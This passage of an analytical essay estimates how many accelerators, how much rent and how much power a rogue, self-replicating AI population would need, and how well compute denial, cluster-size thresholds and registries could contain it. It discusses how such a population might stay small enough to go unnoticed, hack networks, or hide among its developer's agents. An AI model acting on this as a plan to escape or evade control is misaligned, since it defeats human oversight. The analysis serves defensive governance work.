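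The fast copies finish each step in a little under six seconds and the slow ones in about eleven. In total, the slow population completes about 2,750 steps a second and the fast one about 900, so choosing speed reduces total work by about two-thirds. Speed can still be the better choice when part of a job has to be done in order, because extra copies can't shorten that part.

A made-up job shows where the balance lies. Suppose it would take one slow copy 100 hours, 10 of which must be done in sequence, while the other 90 can be divided among any number of copies. Suppose also that copies running at twice the speed need six times the hardware, which is close to the Kimi K3 figures. With *n* slow copies the job takes

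**10 + 90 ÷ *n* hours**

and with the same hardware running *n* ÷ 6 fast copies it takes

**(10 + 540 ÷ *n*) ÷ 2 = 5 + 270 ÷ *n* hours.**

The fast group finishes first if *n* is more than 36. With hardware for 120 slow copies, for example, the slow group needs 10.75 hours and the fast group needs 7.25. With hardware for 12, the slow group needs 17.5 hours and the fast group needs 27.5. A small population is therefore better off running slow copies, unlike a large population working on one hard problem.

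AI research probably includes a lot of work that can't be divided among copies. According to the title of a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, such constraints "could delay a technological singularity" (runaway technological growth) even after research is automated and there are millions of virtual researchers. AI 2027 forecasts a compromise between number and speed in 2027, with many copies running fairly fast, and a shift by companies towards speed in 2028 as additional copies become less useful.

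A rogue AI would face the same choice with different tasks. Slow copies could easily divide up the work of searching thousands of networks for weaknesses. Fast copies would be better at moving through one network before its defenders react, because that work is a sequence of steps.

Some newer measurements suggest that running at moderate speed reduces the number of copies by less than the Kimi K3 figures imply. In AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a system replays recorded programming sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro and must meet set speeds. Forkast reports that GB300 racks ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, the slowest setting. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 61,400 agents per megawatt, presumably for one of the two faster settings, 60 and 180 tokens a second. If so,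 at least tripling the speed reduced the number of copies per megawatt by only a third.

One plausible reason is that at slow speeds the racks run out of memory for the agents' records before they run out of time to generate text, so slowing down further frees little capacity. The penalty becomes severe at extreme speeds, as it did in SemiAnalysis's tests of the same model on GB200 racks.

### Which input changes the answer most

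Doubling any of the three numbers in the formula doubles or halves the share, so the uncertainty in the share depends on how far each number could plausibly be from its estimate. The table starts from a million copies at the middle footprint, which take up 3.1% of the end-2025 operational stock, and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | From | To | Share at each end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
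| Operational stock | 18 million | 12 million | 2.8% to 4.2% | 1.5 |
| Active weights | 50 billion | 300 billion | 1% to 6% | 6 |
| Use of peak speed | 30% | 5% | 1.6% to 9% | 6 |
| Speed of each copy | 50 tokens a second | 150 tokens a second | 3% to 18% | 6 |
| Type of chip (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | GB300 | H200 | 0.3% to 4.5% | 16 |
| Whole footprint range | 0.05 | 5 | 0.3% to 31% | 100 |
| Number of copies | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.3% to 31% | 100 |

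The stock hardly matters by this standard. Knowing the size of one leading closed model would improve the estimate more than an exact count of every accelerator in the world.

The range for speed uses the Kimi K3 benchmark, so it may be too wide for other models. The total range is so wide because the effects can combine. A large model running fast on poorly used accelerators could need a hundred times as many of them as a small, well-run model.

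The number of H100-equivalents a copy needs depends on the type of chip, even though the unit is meant to make chips comparable. In AA-AgentPerf, according to Wccftech, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each H200 only 1.4. A GB300 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one, so a copy took up 0.04 H100-equivalents on the newer chip and 0.7 on the older. One reason may be that eight H200s have barely enough memory for the model's weights plus a few records, whereas a GB300 rack has plenty to spare. Nvidia also credits the fast links that join the 72 chips in a rack. Nvidia produced these numbers in its own tests, on a benchmark that allows extensive tuning, so ordinary operators would probably see a smaller gap.

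Epoch AI's modelling does show a smaller one. Its index of inference performance, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, rates a GB300 as equal to eight H200s, which is about three times the performance per H100-equivalent. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent already has 262,000 tokens on record and adds about 1,000 new ones. It doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure.

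This matters because a rogue AI might not be able to choose its chips. A population limited to older hardware could need three to sixteen times as many H100-equivalents as the same population on the newest racks, and so a proportionally larger share of the world's stock.

The table's range for the number of copies is as wide as its range for the footprint, but better measurement can't narrow it because the number of copies is an assumption. Sometimes the number of copies can instead be estimated from the share of the stock. An analyst who suspected that a rogue AI had 1% of the end-2025 stock, or 160,000 H100-equivalents, could estimate that it was running about 320,000 copies at the middle footprint, with a range from 32,000 to 3.2 million.

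### How the share changes as everything grows

The stock, the efficiency of software and the size of models are all increasing, and they push the share in different directions:

**new share = old share × (growth in copies × growth in footprint) ÷ growth in stock**

The share needed to run a fixed number of copies of the same model falls as the stock grows. A million copies at the middle footprint would need 3.1% of the operational stock at the end of 2025 and 1.2% at the end of 2026. If the stock sold reaches about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, perhaps 87 million would be running, and the share would be 0.6%.

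Counting operations may understate this fall, because the world's capacity to run agents has been growing faster than its 8-bit operations. The growth figures given earlier come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and cover the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but half of the operations. If a population was spread evenly over all the world's chips and its needs stayed the same, its share would have fallen more than fourfold in that year. These dates are a quarter earlier than the check on the stock projection assumed. The 2.6-fold growth in operations therefore implies that makers had sold about 31 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, which is still close to the projected 33 million or so.

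The difference will probably shrink or reverse. Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow more slowly because the jump from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. On its index, one Rubin chip runs 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300, but it counts as 3.4 times as many H100-equivalents. As Rubin chips replace Blackwells in new data centres, shares calculated this way will look too small.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projected about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, starting from 20 million "today" and doubling roughly every nine months. But 20 million was Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, and it counted H100-equivalents, not chips. Doubling every nine months from that date gives 320 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A million copies at the middle footprint would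 need 0.16% of the stock if that total is right, or 0.25% if the total is 200 million H100-equivalents.

Software improvements also lower the footprint. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Much of that decline probably comes from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones, which doesn't help an AI that keeps its original weights.

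If better software halves the footprint over a year while the operational stock grows 2.6-fold, a million copies of a model stolen at the start of the year would go from needing 3.1% of the stock to needing 0.6%. A million copies of the newest model, with three times as many active weights as its predecessor, would need 1.8%. If the newest model had more than about five times as many active weights, they would need more than 3.1%.

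These changes all take years, but a rogue population could grow much faster. In the rogue-replication scenario, it grows from about 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million early in 2027. At the middle footprint, its share of the stock would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and growth in the stock would offset very little of that.

Growth like that can't last long. Another tenfold increase a few months later would take the population to 10 million copies and roughly 8% of a stock of 60 million H100-equivalents. One more would take it to 100 million copies, which would need 50 million H100-equivalents. By then the population would have to take over most of the world's accelerators, switch to a smaller model or stop growing.

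## What a small share shows about denying compute

The shares calculated so far are fractions of all accelerators in operation, but nearly all of those accelerators already have a user. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), rental companies had sold out of on-demand capacity (accelerators rented by the hour without a long contract) for every type of GPU by spring 2026. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

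The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose accordingly, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year. A later report, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, gives increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

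There is no good public figure for how many accelerators are free at any moment, so the table uses two invented figures, 1% and 5% of the operational stock, alongside holdings from the end of 2025. It assumes the middle footprint, at which 30,000 copies need 15,000 H100-equivalents.

| Compared with | H100e | 30,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators in operation | 16 million | 0.09% | 3.1% |
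| Owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese buyers | 3 million | 0.5% | 17% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 1.74 million | 0.9% | 29% |
| CoreWeave's accelerators | 0.85 million | 1.8% | 59% |
| 5% of those in operation (assumed free) | 0.8 million | 1.9% | 63% |
| 1% of those in operation (assumed free) | 0.16 million | 9% | over 100% |

Thirty thousand copies would fit into the spare capacity even if only 1% of accelerators were free. A million copies would take up most of the spare capacity if 5% were free. If only 1% were free, they would need three times the spare capacity, so some of them could run only by displacing other users.

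New hardware arrives quickly, although buyers usually commit to it in advance. On the 2.5-fold growth path, makers sold about 8.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they sell enough every four hours to run 30,000 copies and enough every five days to run a million.

### The rent and the power

Running 15,000 H100-equivalents for a year takes 131 million accelerator-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November 2026, which makes the annual rent about $390 million. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53. The annual rent would be about $360 million at October's transaction price and $460 million at the advertised price.

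Newer chips cost more to rent per H100-equivalent. At the November prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, the annual rent would be about $490 million with B200s or $560 million with B300s. The difference may disappear in practice, because copies probably need fewer H100-equivalents when they run on B300s than when they run on H100s.

The same hardware would draw about 22 megawatts, assuming 1,472 watts for each H100-equivalent. That is as much as about 17,000 average American homes use, by Epoch AI's conversion. The newest chips would need only about 12 megawatts for 15,000 H100-equivalents, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 50 megawatts for about 24,000 B300s in racks.

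Neither the 22 megawatts nor the rent is large for the industry. CoreWeave (2026) reported over 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September, double its total at the start of the year. The 22 megawatts would be 1.3% of that, or about what the company added every ten days in the third quarter, and 1.2% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The rent would be less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

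| Copies | H100e | Power | Rent for a year at $2.95 an hour | Compared with CoreWeave's active power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.7 MW | $13 million | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 22 MW | $390 million | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 740 MW | $13 billion | 43% |
| 10 million | 5 million | 7,400 MW | $130 billion | over four times as much |

These figures would be ten times smaller at the low footprint and ten times larger at the high one. They also assume that prices stay the same, which is unlikely for the larger populations. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A million copies would therefore pay about as much rent as all of its customers combined. The company had already raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter.

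Each copy costs about $1.50 an hour to run at the middle footprint. To cover that cost, a rogue AI would have to earn that much per copy, around the clock. The price has risen since October 2025, when an H100-hour cost $1.70 and the same copy would have cost 85 cents an hour.

### Denial would have to reach small owners

The pessimistic reading of a small share was that governments would have to monitor nearly all the world's accelerators. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 77% of the stock sold by the end of 2025. Even if all seven kept every rogue copy off their machines, the remaining owners, including those in China, would still have about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, 320 times what 30,000 copies need.

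Most of those accelerators would be busy too. If 5% of them were free, they could host about 480,000 copies at the middle footprint, or 48,000 at the high one. Action by seven companies would therefore limit the population but leave room for tens of thousands of copies. Denying those copies compute would require control over much smaller owners.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted rules that go that far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt to dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the terms of the current draft:

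- The agreement covers clusters of accelerators above 16 H100-equivalents.
- Training runs above 10²² operations require monitoring.
- Post-training, the further training of a model after its first and largest stage, may not exceed 10²³ operations.
- No training run of any kind may exceed 10²⁴ operations.

MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. MIRI chose the thresholds to prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household and personal use.

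The table shows why the threshold is so low. It lists how long clusters of three sizes would take to reach each limit at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the share AI 2027 assumes for training.

| Cluster | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 750 H100e | 5 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 15,000 H100e | 14 minutes | 2 hours | 1 day |

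A cluster too small for the agreement to cover would need two and a half years to reach the prohibited level. By then its owner's model would be far out of date.

MIRI set the threshold with training in mind, but it falls close to the smallest hardware that can hold a large model. The agreement would cover a server of eight B300s but not one of eight H100s, even though eight H100s can hold Mistral Large 4 at four-bit precision. An agreement meant to prevent running large models as well as training them would need a lower threshold or a separate one for memory.

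A low threshold also creates a lot of administrative work. The 3 million H100-equivalents belonging to the smaller owners could make up as many as 187,500 clusters of 16. A threshold of 750 would cut the maximum to 4,000. The true numbers would be lower, because many of these accelerators sit in larger clusters, but lowering the threshold could still take a registry from thousands of entries to tens of thousands.

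The 750 comes from a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for some rentals of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had previously advised that they did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule applies to data centres in any country that use chips subject to US controls and serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

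Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", counted across one data centre or several linked ones. AI 2027's forecast also uses this measure, which multiplies operations by bits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the threshold to about 750 H100s. At the middle footprint, that many H100s could run 1,500 copies, more than the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

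BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, so it isn't aimed at rogue AI. Suppliers must find out where a data centre's customers are headquartered and who owns them, and a rogue AI has neither a headquarters nor an owner. But Jones Day notes that suppliers must treat a refusal to give this information as a warning sign. A government that wanted to deny compute to a rogue AI could build on those checks by lowering the threshold and requiring every customer to name a responsible person.

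### What denial could achieve

Denying compute works much better against large populations than against small ones. A million copies would draw about 740 megawatts, two-thirds as much as Amazon's New Carlisle campus, and outsiders can already track sites of that size. Epoch AI uses its data on xAI's operating data centres to estimate how many accelerators the company owns. Governments can also require operators to disclose information that outsiders can't see. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

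Twenty-two megawatts would be much harder to pick out. To grow to a million, the 30,000 copies would need 33 times as much hardware and rent, and at some point they would become conspicuous. A population might therefore survive at one size but be unable to grow to a larger one.

Controls on new chips would also take effect faster than the size of the existing stock suggests, because the stock is growing so quickly. If governments registered every accelerator sold from the start of 2027, nearly half of a stock of 100 million would be registered by the end of that year. The registered chips would also be the most efficient, so a population limited to unregistered hardware would need several times as many H100-equivalents.

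Denying compute to a rogue AI would not require every country to take part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce a halt on superintelligence without worldwide adoption. The argument relies partly on deterring governments that refuse to join. Deterrence would probably work less well against a rogue AI, which has no territory or trade to lose, but control over the chip supply would affect it just as it would affect a government.

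On an optimistic reading, a small share means that people could run 99 copies for every rogue one. Against 30,000 rogue copies, that would take about 3 million defending copies and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Renting them at $2.95 an hour each would cost about $38 billion a year. Running ten defenders for each rogue copy would cost about $3.9 billion a year, which a large government or a group of companies could afford. But in a sold-out market, either plan would take accelerators away from paying customers, and the accelerators' owners might delay until the damage was obvious.

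### How researchers have argued about it

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI safety researchers had paid too little attention to AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return, so researchers should first work towards a nonproliferation treaty. The online discussion of the essay contains one of the more careful public exchanges on whether denying these systems compute would work.

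One commenter thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled new chips more carefully. He said he did not expect them to claim 5% or more of all GPUs. But he thought rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, even with a concerted effort. He compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived determined campaigns against them.

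These two views are compatible. Five per cent of the accelerators running at the end of 2025 was 800,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.6 million copies at the middle footprint. A population of 30,000 would need less than a fiftieth of those accelerators. Governments could therefore hold rogue AIs far below 5% and still leave them enough compute for a population the size of a large organisation.

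Another participant replied that the more labour rogue AIs had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He conceded that crime by AI agents would be hard to stop, but thought that stopping them from paying for compute would be relatively easy. A third participant doubted this, because it would mean policing the sale and rental of single servers with eight H100s. Such a server is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would cover, and far below the US threshold.

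One of the same participants argued that if countries could agree to slow AI development sharply, they could also agree to throttle rogue agents. Another replied that this would reduce the danger without removing it, and that capable AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work. The 20% was a rough personal judgement. But a population with 0.1% of the world's accelerators could still interfere with an agreement, a risk that its share of the stock doesn't measure.

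The sharpest criticism of Segerie was that such AIs would have to survive at the edges of society while keeping up with the leading laboratories on far less hardware. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other AI systems on sensitive work, and some of those might be untrustworthy too. That possibility is also the main weakness of the optimistic conclusion, because having 99% of the hardware is an advantage only if the models running on it do what their owners want.

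A rogue AI skilled at hacking would probably not end up with more computing power than the laboratories, although another commenter suggested it could. Matching OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have taken well over half of the accelerator capacity that the smaller owners outside China held, or a large part of a hyperscaler's fleet. Ordinary computers are far more numerous than accelerators, but they add little capacity for running frontier models.

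Another objection was economic. Companies that run AI agents for profit would compete with rogue AIs, lowering the price of AI services and raising the price of compute until little margin remained. The rise in rental prices in 2026 fits the prediction about compute. Higher compute prices would squeeze an AI that paid for its hardware, but not one that used someone else's without paying.

### An AI on its developer's own machines

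An AI that misused its developer's hardware would not need to rent any. Its share should be measured against that developer's accelerators, since those are the ones it could reach. Running 30,000 copies would take up 0.9% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 or 2.4% of SpaceXAI's, compared with 0.09% of the world's.

Even these shares may be too small to notice. At the middle footprint, the agents in the Hugging Face incident would have needed 0.03% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and they had permission to run because they were taking part in an evaluation. A company that already runs large numbers of agents could lose control of some of them without any change in its hardware use. To detect this, it would have to monitor what the agents were doing.

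Switching the hardware off is easier in this case because the owner is known and has a strong incentive to cooperate, but it can still involve several companies. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, on accelerators that OpenAI doesn't operate. If a fault lay in the model itself, OpenAI would need them to act as well.

Registries and customer checks would help little here, since the data centres would already be registered and the customer would be a well-known company. Similarly, one participant in the discussion of Segerie's essay wrote that evidence that an AI couldn't survive on its own would be reassuring about rogue agents, but an AI might still do serious harm through the access its developer had given it.

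### Compute for self-improvement

The shares leave out the hardware for experiments and training, which an AI would need to improve itself. The leading companies use a lot of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. In 2024, a larger part went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs.

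If the even split still held in December 2025, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. That would be 5.4% of the operational stock, or 58 times what 30,000 copies need to run. A rogue AI trying to match OpenAI's pace would therefore need a share closer to 5% than to 0.1%, unless its research were much more efficient. A share that large would be expensive and easy to notice.

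Slower progress would take less compute. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, which implies perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 for each. The 15,000 that host 30,000 copies would fall somewhat short of one such run, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The copies would also have to stop work while the hardware was used for training. One commenter on Segerie's essay pointed out that a rogue AI might take the laboratories' improvements instead of making its own, and would then need little more than the hardware to run them.

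Training also depends more than inference on having many accelerators in one place. If 15,000 H100-equivalents were closely connected, they could reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. Split into clusters of 16, they could run many copies of a model small enough to fit, but each cluster would need two and a half years to reach that level alone. A strict limit on cluster size would therefore do more to stop a rogue AI from improving itself than to stop it from running.
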